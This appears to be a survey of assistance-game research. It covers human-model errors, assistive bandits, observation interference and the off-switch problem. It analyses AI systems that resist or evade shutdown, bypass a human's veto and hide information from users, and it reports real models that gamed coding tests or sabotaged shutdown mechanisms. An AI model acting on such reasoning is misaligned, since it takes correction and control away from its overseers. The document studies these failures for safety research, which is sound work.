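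The paper uses the theorem to justify a simplification. It defines the human's policy as a rule that depends only on the state and θ, citing the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. But in Corollary 1 the human's action can also depend on the robot's belief. Suppose a person wants one of four drinks and can put her mug on the left or right twice, and the state does not record the first placement. If her rule uses only the state and θ, she cannot plan to put the mug on the left and then on the right, so she can reliably signal only two drinks. If she also tracks what the robot has inferred, she can signal all four. The imitation models in the study used the history because it improved their predictions of people.

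### Language models and interfaces

*AssistanceZero* also outlines how one might train a language-model assistant in this way, but leaves this to future work. The messages would be the actions, the conversation so far would be the state, and θ would be a task description. One language model would play a user who knows the task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that merely convinced the simulated user that it had succeeded would still score badly with the judge. The assistant would also have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because a longer conversation could earn more reward than a plausible first answer.

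In this design, the language model that plays the user is the fixed human policy. If it answers every question, the assistant will learn to ask more questions than real users are willing to answer.

In related research on user interfaces, Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) propose a model in which a user and an assistant act in a shared task. The assistant repeatedly rearranges the task to improve the user's experience, and both receive rewards and penalties in the task.

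### When the model is wrong

The solution to an assistance POMDP is guaranteed to be optimal only if the human behaves as the model assumes. How much an error in the model worsens the result depends on which part is wrong and on what the robot can do.

Fern and colleagues have a reassuring result for errors in the prior. In their narrower model, where a bad offer of help does no harm, a wrong prior adds only one term to the limit on the expected number of rejected offers, which becomes

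$$H(P)+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,P').$$

Here *P* is the true distribution over goals, *P′* is the one the assistant uses, *H* is entropy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Suppose someone uses four folders with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, which gives an entropy of 1.75 bits. If the assistant wrongly treats the folders as equally likely, the divergence is 0.25 bits, so the limit on rejected offers rises only from 1.75 to 2.

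Errors about how a person behaves can do much more harm, especially when she can't decline the robot's help. In the office-supplies game, a robot that read her bundles the wrong way round did worse than one that ignored her. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) found a similar result with simulated people who were still learning which options they liked. An assistant with the correct model of their learning improved the results of all four kinds of suboptimal learner, but one that assumed they already knew what they wanted and chose almost optimally could leave them worse off than no assistant.

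### Learning the model and staying unsure of it

A robot can learn how people behave. Fern and colleagues suggested starting from the assumption that a person is close to rational and adjusting the model as evidence arrives, so that the assistant is useful early on. The Minecraft researchers built their human models from only 18 recorded sessions. But people may behave differently once they have help, so a model learned from recordings of people working alone may predict them less well. In the Minecraft study, a model that imitated people building alone predicted assisted people only slightly less well than one trained on assisted sessions, with a cross-entropy of 2.15 against 2.06.

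No amount of data would correct some errors. Someone with θ = 0.8 who always made the bundle she liked least would make two staples, just as a rational person with θ = 0.2 does. In a 2020 interview on AXRP, Rohin Shah agreed with the host that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a perfect optimizer from someone who does the exact opposite with the opposite reward. The robot needs a further assumption, such as Fern and colleagues' assumption of near-rationality. Even a correctly diagnosed problem may be hard to fix. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a blog post that looks back at work on people who are still learning, describes explicit modelling of human learning as hard.

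A designer who is unsure which biases a person has can make them part of the hidden state, next to θ. The robot then keeps a belief about both and can plan to learn about either. Suppose a person puts her mug on the left for tea and on the right for coffee. She wants the same drink on three mornings, and the robot sees left, left, right. A careful person puts the mug in the wrong place 10 per cent of the time and a careless one 40 per cent. The robot starts with equal probabilities for the two drinks. If it is unsure whether she is careful or careless, it starts with equal probabilities for those too.

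| What the robot assumes | Probability of tea | Probability that she is careless |
|---|---|---|
| She is certainly careful | 90% | 0% |
| She may be careful or careless | 68% | 73% |

If the right drink is worth 1 and asking her reduces the payoff by 0.2, the first robot makes tea without asking, because it expects 0.9 from making tea and 0.8 from asking. The second robot asks, because its uncertainty about her habits makes it more cautious about her wishes. This is sensible if she might be careless, but the method still covers only the habits that the designer thought to include. If she were using the opposite code, both robots would misread her, and the second robot's belief that she might be careless would not correct the mistake.

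A more radical response is to stop inferring what she wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase the human's empowerment, roughly how much her actions influence what happens. Its method beat earlier ones on synthetic benchmarks and worked in *Overcooked*. Maximizing empowerment avoids errors in the estimate of θ but replaces the shared reward with a different objective. A robot that maximizes her influence might keep both the kettle and the coffee machine ready even if she only drinks tea.

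## Checking who sees what

The 2016 theorem applies only if θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. Many assistants already in use don't meet this condition. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) points out that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can search the web and return only a summary. The assistant has then read pages that the user never sees, and the user knows things about her work that she hasn't typed. The theorem also assumes that she knows θ when play begins, though people often discover what they want by trying things.

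### When each side has its own sensors

Suppose the robot and the human each have a sensor that the other cannot read, and each sensor reads high or low at every step. The coordinator's hidden state then has to include both private histories, as in other Dec-POMDPs. After ten steps, each player has 1,024 possible private histories, so a game with 100 states of the world and ten values of θ has just over a billion hidden states, compared with 1,000 under Theorem 1.

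The robot's prescription, no longer a single action, needs 1,024 entries. The human's needs 10,240, one for each combination of history and θ.

The coordinator's method still works when the players have private observations. Nayyar and colleagues proved that there is a team-optimal pair of policies in which each player uses only its own private information and a common belief, but that belief now covers the state, θ and both private histories. Emmons and colleagues note that an assistance game with private observations is in general as hard as any two-player Dec-POMDP, and so is NEXP-hard.

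A designer can recover much of the loss by making the players share what they see, even after a delay. Suppose each player learns the other's readings after three steps. Only each player's latest three readings are then private, so each player has eight possible private histories and the pair has 64 combinations, however long the game lasts. If the players never share anything, including their actions, the coordinator learns nothing during play and must choose every prescription in advance.

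It also matters whether private information keeps arriving. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a game in which the human privately knows θ and the AI system privately knows one fact of its own, ω. Both are fixed from the start, so with ten values of θ and four of ω, there are 40 combinations at every step. But the two players no longer hold the same belief, since each combines the public record with a different private fact.

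### Why a helpful assistant might hide something

Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant that shares the human's payoff would ever interfere with what the human sees. They call one signal less informative than another if someone could generate it from the other without knowing the state of the world. For example, a blurred photograph is less informative than a sharp one, because anyone can blur the sharp one. An action interferes with observations if the assistant has another action that has the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but gives the human a more informative signal.

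In one example, the assistant has no reason to interfere with what the human sees. It tries to install software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it is not, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, running the experiment is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −0.5 on average, so she does nothing. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and the pair averages 0.5. An optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, which reveals its own failures. Lang and co-authors had earlier shown that RLHF can reward a model for hiding error messages.

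More generally, if the human sees everything the assistant sees, then in some optimal pair the assistant never interferes. To prove this, Emmons and colleagues start with an optimal pair in which the assistant does interfere. They replace each interfering action with its more informative alternative and have the human mentally blur the signal before acting on it. She then behaves as before, so the payoff is the same.

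That proof fails when the assistant knows something she does not, because she can't tell what it would have hidden. Suppose she asks for a list of the ten versions of CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. The list shows her which versions are available, but only the assistant knows which are compatible with her other software. The assistant can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. She and the assistant both score 1 if the version she picks is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

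In the formal version of the example, every combination of available and compatible versions is equally likely, as long as at least one version is both. Her choice works about 53 per cent of the time if the assistant leaves the list alone, and always works if the assistant removes every incompatible version. Every optimal pair in this game therefore includes interfering actions, even though the two players share a payoff and the human plays optimally.

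The list shows her what is available, and it is also the assistant's only means of telling her what is compatible. If the assistant always shows the full list, it cannot tell her this, so seeing more options can leave her worse off. The standard theorem that more information never hurts, because it can always be ignored, applies to a single decision-maker.

Whether the shortened list is less informative depends on what she knows about the assistant. If she knows only that some versions may be missing, it is a degraded copy of the full list, but if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can infer from it which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference, which applies to whole policies and accounts for what she can infer if she knows the policy. The table shows their results under both definitions.

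| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| The assistant has no private information | Some optimal pair has no interfering actions |
| The assistant has private information and no other way to share it | In some games, every optimal pair has interfering actions |
| The assistant can send the human unlimited free messages | Some optimal pair has no interfering actions |
| Any game | Some optimal pair has no interfering policy |
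| The human won't give up immediate reward to inform the assistant | In some games, an optimal assistant has to interfere in both senses, even if it has no private information or can send messages |
| Both players can send unlimited free messages | Some optimal pair has no interference in either sense, even if the human won't give up immediate reward |
| The human makes Boltzmann-rational mistakes | In some games, the best assistant interferes in both senses, even if neither player has private information |

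### Interfering to learn, and interfering to simplify

An assistant can also gain by altering what the human sees in order to learn about θ. In another example, a human picks one of two computers for a job. Both use ordinary processors, one made by AMD and the other by Intel, and getting the make she prefers gives a reward of 1. The assistant will later choose for her between a computer built around ordinary processors and one built around graphics chips, and choosing the type she prefers gives a reward of 10.

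Suppose the assistant starts out considering each of her possible preferences equally likely. If it shows her the two computers as they are, she picks her favourite make and gets 1. Her choice reveals nothing about graphics chips, so the assistant later guesses, which is worth 5 on average, for a total of 6. If it makes one computer look like a graphics machine, her choice reveals her preference about graphics chips. She then gets her favourite make only half the time, but the assistant's later choice is always right, and the total averages 10.5.

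She could use a code to reach the same 10.5 without being misled, such as picking the first computer if she likes graphics chips and the second if she does not. But she and the assistant would have to agree on the code, and she would sometimes have to take the make she likes less. If she could tell the assistant her preference, with nothing deducted for doing so, the total would be 11. Emmons and colleagues accept that asking is sensible for a single decision but think it would become tiresome over many. They also expect people and assistants to misunderstand each other's messages sometimes, so they do not think a chat window removes the problem.

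The Boltzmann-rational case is different, because nobody has anything to communicate. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. She can learn from the manual which setting is better and by how much, but from a short summary she learns only which is better, so she values that setting at 4. At β = 1, she picks the better setting 98.2 per cent of the time with the summary, whereas with the manual she picks it 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9 per cent when it is worth 7. Her average payoff is 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so the assistant should hide the manual.

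The gain is small and depends on a particular model of error. At β = 0.1, the same formula gives 2.60 with the manual and 2.39 with the summary, so the assistant should show her the manual. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying people are more likely to misread a long document, but the calculation includes no penalty for reading. When the summary does better, it is because she would choose carelessly if she learned from the manual that little was at stake. They leave tests with human subjects to future work.

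The paper's own experiment simulates a shopping game in which the human and the assistant have different information about five products. Each product has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees the first quality of every product, and the assistant sees the second quality of some of them. The assistant may hide products from the human before she chooses, and it does best to hide those it expects to have the lowest second quality.

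Over 30,000 simulated games per setting, hiding products always lowered the payoff when the assistant had no private information. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding, up to a point. If the human chose almost at random, it did best to hide four of the five and so make the choice for her. For a human who always picks the best product she can see, one can calculate the averages exactly:

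| Products hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant sees no second qualities | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Assistant sees all five | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.33 |

If the assistant could tell her the second quality of all five products, the average would rise to 1.48. Hiding products achieves a little over half of that gain.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the game and the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. Interference makes her less certain without making her beliefs systematically wrong. Real users rarely know the policy, though. Someone who doesn't know about the CUDA filter will think the missing versions are unavailable, and she couldn't tell a helpful filter from one that steers her towards a particular supplier. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could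 disclose when they interfere and let users override it.

### When the human does not yet know what she wants

Someone who has never eaten durian can't tell a robot whether to buy it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, which Lawrence Chan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two co-authors published in 2019, studies a simple game in which the human doesn't yet know what they like. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, offers several options called arms, each with an unknown average reward. In each round, the human suggests an arm, the robot pulls that arm or a different one, and only the human sees the reward. Regret measures how much less the pair earns than it would by always pulling the best arm.

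Neither player knows θ at the start of this game. The human's private information is her record of rewards, which grows every round. If each pull either gives a reward or doesn't, ten rounds can produce 1,024 records. A coordinator could still plan for both players, but would have to prescribe an action for each possible record. If the human instead follows a fixed learning rule, the robot faces a POMDP whose hidden state contains θ and whatever she has learned so far.

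The robot's task is easy if the human already knows what she wants and makes only occasional mistakes. It can pull whichever arm she has suggested most often, and its total expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long they play. The same rule can fail badly if she is still learning. Suppose a familiar arm gives a reward of 1 on 50 per cent of pulls, and a new arm gives the same reward on 80 per cent. She tries the new arm once, gets nothing, and from then on suggests whichever arm has the better average so far. Once the familiar arm is also her most frequent suggestion, the robot pulls it every time. She never sees evidence that would change her mind, so the pair keeps earning an average of 0.3 less per round than the new arm would give.

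The robot can prevent this by exploring on her behalf. It keeps trying every arm, but less and less often. The rest of the time, it pulls the arm she has suggested most. The paper proves that the average regret then falls to zero if she suggests the arm with the best average reward so far more often than any other. In a variant where the robot either pulls an arm itself or lets her do it, the trained robot first tried the arms for her, then watched what she chose, then kept to her apparent favourite.

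A person who learns badly alone can be easy to help. Suppose she sticks with an arm after it pays and switches after it does not, a rule known as win-stay-lose-shift. With two arms that pay 90 and 50 per cent of the time, she spends a sixth of her rounds on the worse one, however long she plays. But each suggestion tells the robot whether the last pull paid. The robot can therefore reconstruct every reward and do as well as the best player who sees the rewards directly. Her suggestions have to carry enough information for this to work. To pull the wrong one of *N* arms with probability at most *f*, the robot needs at least

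$$(1-f)\log_2 N-1$$

bits from them about which arm is best. For 16 arms and a 10 per cent error rate, this is 2.6 bits.

The researchers then trained neural networks to play the robot in games with four arms and 50 rounds. The table gives the change in total reward compared with a simulated human playing alone.

| How the simulated human learns | Robot has the correct model | Robot assumes she already knows what she wants |
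|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as she thinks it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms she is unsure about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal rule | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With help, the win-stay-lose-shift player had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner playing alone. The near-optimal learner did slightly worse with help than alone, even when the robot had the correct model of her. The robot could have avoided this by copying her, so the loss reflects imperfect training. Across the learning rules, regret with the robot's help tended to be lower when the player's suggestions carried more information about the best arm (r = −0.82).

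### What came of the bandit work

Chan has since reviewed the paper himself, rather critically. He still thinks that people often learn their preferences only through experience, and that it matters whether a robot models this. He considers the copying robot's failure the main result. The paper called it surprising that an informative human can be easier to help than a skilled one, but he now finds this obvious. He worries that the game is too simple to be interesting, and wishes the paper had applied its idea to data from real people. He thinks nobody in AI safety has really built on the work, mainly because assistance games proved too hard to apply to large models.

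Later work has studied the same problem. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021), the robot sees the rewards and uses a model of the human's risk aversion to correct her choices. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, name Chan's paper as the closest to their own. They study an observer who watches someone learn but does not help her, and they allow for environments whose state changes.

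They prove that what the observer can find out depends on how the person learns. If her average regret falls to zero, the observer can do nearly as well as she does by repeating her last choice, but no method can guarantee a good estimate of what each option is worth to her. Someone who settles on coffee makes the same choices whether tea is worth almost as much to her or almost nothing. If she is Boltzmann-rational and her own estimates approach the truth, she still sometimes chooses the worse option, and the observer can work out the differences in value from how often she chooses each one. At β = 1, someone who ends up choosing coffee three times as often as tea values it about 1.1 points more. A robot needs these differences to decide, for example, whether coffee is worth a ten-minute wait.

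### Questions to ask of a proposed system

A designer can check whether the human knows the value of each input that affects the robot's choice when the robot makes the choice. A log that she could open but never does is, in practice, private to the robot. The designer should also check whether the robot knows what guides the human's choices, which could include a phone call it did not hear.

**Is it common knowledge?** Both sides must see the same thing, and each must know that the other has seen it, and so on. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a woman wants coffee and a 40 per cent chance she wants tea. It sees where she puts her mug, and reads left as tea and right as coffee. She doesn't know it is watching, and puts the mug on either side with equal probability. The robot then makes the right drink half the time. If it ignored the mug and made coffee, it would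 be right 60 per cent of the time.

If the robot has private evidence about θ, the human can't work out what it believes, even if she knows its prior, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume. She therefore can't tell how much she still needs to teach it.

**Does the human know what she wants at the start?** Even recent models usually assume that she does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ change from round to round, but the human still observes it before acting in each round. That assumption may be reasonable for someone reordering printer paper, but it is much less reasonable for someone new to a film service, whose first choices are partly experiments. If the service treats those choices as evidence of settled preferences and shows her only similar films, she may never find out that she likes other kinds.

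## Judging claims about safety and shutdown

People often argue that a robot in an assistance game will let the human correct it or switch it off, because its payoff is the human's payoff. Researchers call a system that accepts correction corrigible, though Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the word more narrowly, for a robot whose result the human can steer through her moves in the game. The theorem that reduces an assistance game to a POMDP doesn't establish that the robot will accept correction or shutdown, because it concerns the value of a pair of policies and doesn't cover an off switch. The argument for that claim comes from a separate and much smaller model.

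### The off-switch game

A machine can resist being switched off without having a survival instinct. If its objective is to fetch coffee, it has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether the machine's uncertainty about the objective removes that reason.

In their game, the robot is considering one action, which is worth *U* to the human. She knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once and bypass the switch, propose the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off. The table gives the payoff to both players.

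| Robot's choice | She presses the switch | She lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Propose and wait | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human presses the switch exactly when *U* is negative, so waiting yields max(*U*, 0). Whatever *U* turns out to be, this is at least *U* and at least 0. Both comparisons survive averaging, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

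The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Acting at once is worth *G* − *L*, where *G* = E[max(*U*, 0)] is the expected benefit and *L* = E[max(−*U*, 0)] is the expected harm. Waiting is worth *G*, so it gains *L*, the expected harm her veto prevents.

This works only because her decision depends on *U*. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would give the robot a mixture of *U* and 0, and it could always do at least as well by choosing for itself.

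Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. (These figures are simple arithmetic, not taken from the paper.) Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7, switching off is worth 0, and waiting for a human who never errs is worth 9. Now let her make the wrong decision with probability ε, whichever decision is right. Waiting is then worth

$$0.9\times10\times(1-\varepsilon)-0.1\times20\times\varepsilon=9-11\varepsilon,$$

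so the robot should wait only if ε is below 2/11, about 18 per cent. In general, waiting beats acting at once when ε < *L*/(*G* + *L*). The more confident the robot is that its action is good, the smaller *L* becomes and the fewer mistakes it will tolerate. If the bad outcome had a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the limit would fall to about 2 per cent.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example with an even lower limit. Rob, an assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice a hotel, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer misleads Rob more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, he does better by booking without asking.

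Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their result to the theorem that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker. Neth points out that deferring differs from learning, because someone who learns can still ignore the information. For example, with an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice, but it will book the hotel whatever she says. The theorem also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes refuse free information. Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, so a real system would have to approximate it.

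The 2016 paper accepts that a robot should sometimes overrule people. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not offer the child a big red off switch. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right]-|\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that she lets the action go ahead and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her decision responds to *U*. The second is what the robot would lose if her corrections had nothing to do with *U*. For the toddler, the first term is close to zero.

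Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. In the paper's simulations, the human did best when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a similar balance, in which a robot that is too sure about an irrational human has less reason to let her switch it off, while one that is too unsure is too inefficient to be useful.

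### Errors in the robot's objective

So far the robot has had the right formula for the human's reward and has been missing only the value of one unknown. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens if a programmer gets the formula wrong.

In his game, the human recommends actions and the robot decides whether to follow them. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is always worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. Nine robots in ten have this formula. The tenth has a sign error and uses 2 + 52θ instead, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54 and takes it regardless of θ. There is a 5 per cent chance that the robot is faulty and θ = 1, in which case the human loses 50, which averages to a loss of 2.5 per game. She can never earn more than 2, so her expected payoff is negative whatever she does.

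An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Under the faulty formula, the risky action scores higher than shutdown for both values of θ, so a shutdown order tells the robot nothing that would change its choice. The robot can be as uncertain about θ as its designers intended and still ignore the order.

Carey then tries several repairs:

- **Hard-coded obedience.** The robot always shuts down when told to. The human can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky route anyway, which earns her 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot that can avoid the states where the switch works will do so.
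- **A large reward for shutting down.** A faulty robot now obeys, but a sound one also shuts down when it should be working, and the human gets nothing from either.
- **Compensation for lost reward.** Shutting down earns the robot what it would have expected to earn by continuing. It then accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch costs it a little, and avoids the switch if doing so brings a small gain.

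Testing the robot's model against the human's behaviour can fail too. Milli and co-authors proposed a robot that obeys for a trial period, checks how well it predicts the human's orders, and keeps obeying if it predicts them badly. Carey describes a robot whose model does not distinguish a good action from a bad one. It predicts her orders perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the bad action every time.

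He says that small changes to his examples would show the same problems arising from a wrong prior or discount rate. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still cites his result as a limit on what uncertainty can achieve.

Designers install a shutdown switch for cases where something else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the prior and the reward formula being right. Carey favoured a small shutdown module that people can verify separately, inside a system with no incentive to remove or evade it. He thought such a system was feasible but did not build one.

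The office-supplies game shows what can happen when the prior excludes the human's true θ. Suppose the designer's prior allows only θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8, with equal probability, but the human has θ = 0.49. The optimal plan is then expert demonstration, which assigns probability zero to the human making one of each. If she does so anyway, the theorem does not determine the robot's reply, and a policy can be optimal whatever it does at that point. A robot that falls back on its prior makes 50 of each, for a total reward of 51, while one that makes 90 staples brings the total to only 46.9.

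If she makes two staples instead, the robot becomes certain that θ is 0.2 and proposes 90 staples. She asks for 50 of each, which is worth 4.1 more to her. The robot calculates that this change would leave her 22 worse off, so it treats her request as a slip if its model allows for slips. Later evidence can't correct the robot's belief, because it gave her true θ, 0.49, a probability of zero from the start.

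### When the robot knows something she does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, gives each side private information. Emmons and colleagues found that a helpful assistant may interfere with what the human sees under the same condition.

In their example, an assistant writes code to delete some files. The human knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

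| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a human with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while one with version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The pair earns 1 on average. Under the best pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75. The whole gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0. This yields 3, but the human would have refused it because she couldn't rule out a crash. The assistant bypasses her half the time under these policies, even though she is perfectly rational and shares its payoff.

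Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. A second example has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always asks, and the pair earns 1. If she sees the whole number, the best assistant runs type A at once and asks only about type B, and the pair earns 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant always asked. Seeing the whole number lets her veto exactly the case worth −5, but only if she knows that every question concerns type B.

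Garber and colleagues prove that deference can also fall when the assistant knows less, when it can send more messages, or when the human can send fewer. The payoff never falls when either side learns more or can send more messages, if both play optimally. If the human knows everything the assistant knows, or the assistant can tell her all of it, at least one optimal pair of policies has the assistant always wait. Limited communication between them does not guarantee this.

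Bypassing her is good for her as measured by the game's payoff function. The researchers reply that a payoff function may leave out part of what a person cares about, in which case losing her veto matters. They do not establish how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

### Fully updated deference

Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer, but the robot can reduce its uncertainty. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the resulting objection, which is associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

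Suppose an AI system is uncertain which of three goals is correct and starts to pursue the first. Its programmers try to shut it down, so it rules that goal out and considers the other two equally likely. For illustration, let the correct goal be worth 10 if the system pursues it fully, let a compromise be worth 4 under either remaining goal, and let the humans achieve 6 by themselves, since they know which goal is correct. Shutdown is then worth more than the compromise. But the system could also avoid shutdown, find out which goal is correct and pursue it. That is worth 10 minus the value lost in finding out, so the system accepts shutdown only if it would lose more than 4. A system that foresees a smaller loss has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

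Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed a version of this problem. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, and they warned that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn, and then decide. In the earlier example, waiting for a human who errs 5 per cent of the time is worth 8.45. If the robot could learn *U* by itself, losing *c* in value to do so, acting alone would be worth 9 − *c*, so it would bypass her whenever *c* was below 0.55.

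Making the correct goal impossible to learn would not help. Arbital notes that the robot defers because it expects human behaviour to track the correct goal, but if behaviour does track the goal, the robot can learn it by watching people.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky about the objection. Russell answered that a system could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior had ruled out the true one. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously and ask permission while it had doubts. Observing is also an action, and people may want to stop it, for instance if the robot is blocking a railway line. He added that a prior might exclude the true goal but include one that gives people 99.9 per cent of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

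Yudkowsky replied that the system stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. It then maximizes the average of the remaining goals, and he expects that average to be far from what people want under any rule anyone can currently write down. If a rule did lead to the right goal, people would have no need to switch the system off, but the system would still not let them.

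Russell's reply succeeds only under demanding conditions. The prior has to include the truth or something close to it, the model of human behaviour has to be right, and the evidence has to distinguish the true goal from its rivals. A broad prior alone doesn't guarantee such evidence, since opposite goals can produce the same behaviour. If all three conditions hold, the robot knows what the human wants by the time it no longer gains by deferring to her, and overruling her mistakes benefits her.

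When the prior is wrong, more evidence can make things worse. Suppose the robot that allows only θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8 watches a Boltzmann-rational human with θ = 0.49 and β = 1. She makes two staples 34.0 per cent of the time and two paperclips 32.7 per cent. After 50,000 choices, the robot will almost certainly have concluded from this slight difference that θ is 0.2. She loses only 4.1 points out of 50 through its error, which partly supports Russell's point about near misses, but Carey's sign error leads to a loss of 50 where the safe action would have earned 1.

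The limit raised in the objection is therefore real. Uncertainty can make a robot defer while it learns, but it does not provide an off switch that works when the learning has gone wrong. Neth observes that the approach was meant to spare designers from having to specify the right reward, and that specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more optimistic. It treats a human request to shut down as a credible signal, and argues that an agent that cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between obeying the request and evading it. Like Russell's argument, this one assumes that the agent already cares about what people want.

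### From the game to the machine

The robot in an assistance game pursues the human's payoff by definition, but someone building a real system has to write an objective or train a model on one. Only testing, not a proof about the game, can establish what that system then pursues.

MIRI's side of the 2022 exchange also argued that nobody knows how to give a deep-learning system this kind of uncertainty, because training rewards behaviour and has no obvious place for a belief about human goals. Russell answered that the difficulty is specific to deep learning, which future systems may combine with methods that are easier to program. *AssistanceZero* has since trained a neural network to predict a hidden house plan and help build it, so the difficulty can be overcome in at least one setting. But the researchers had the plan and could score every block against it. Developers have no such record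 of a real user's θ, so they have to train on a substitute, such as her ratings or another model's judgement.

Describing a system as the solution to a POMDP does not make it safe either. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) states a "no-go" proposition for agents that simply maximize expected reward in a POMDP. It assumes that shutdown earns 0 forever and that the written reward gives positive values to some states people consider catastrophic. An agent that maximizes this reward prefers staying in those states to shutting down.

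Two reports from 2025 document the gap in working systems. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* describes a model that learned during training to make coding tests pass without writing the code the tests were meant to check. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* reports that several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when told not to interfere with it. Neither result contradicts the off-switch theorem, since nobody had shown that these models were maximizing a user's payoff under well-calibrated uncertainty. The shutdown tests also don't establish why the models sabotaged the mechanism.

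Tests could also distinguish between reasons for obedience. A robot that defers for the reason given in the off-switch game should stop deferring once it is confident enough or its user makes enough mistakes. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −20, it should stop once the user's error rate passes 18 per cent. A robot with hard-coded obedience should keep deferring at any error rate. If an assistant accepts shutdown even when it is confident and its user is often wrong, the off-switch theorem does not explain its behaviour, though the behaviour is still useful evidence about the assistant.
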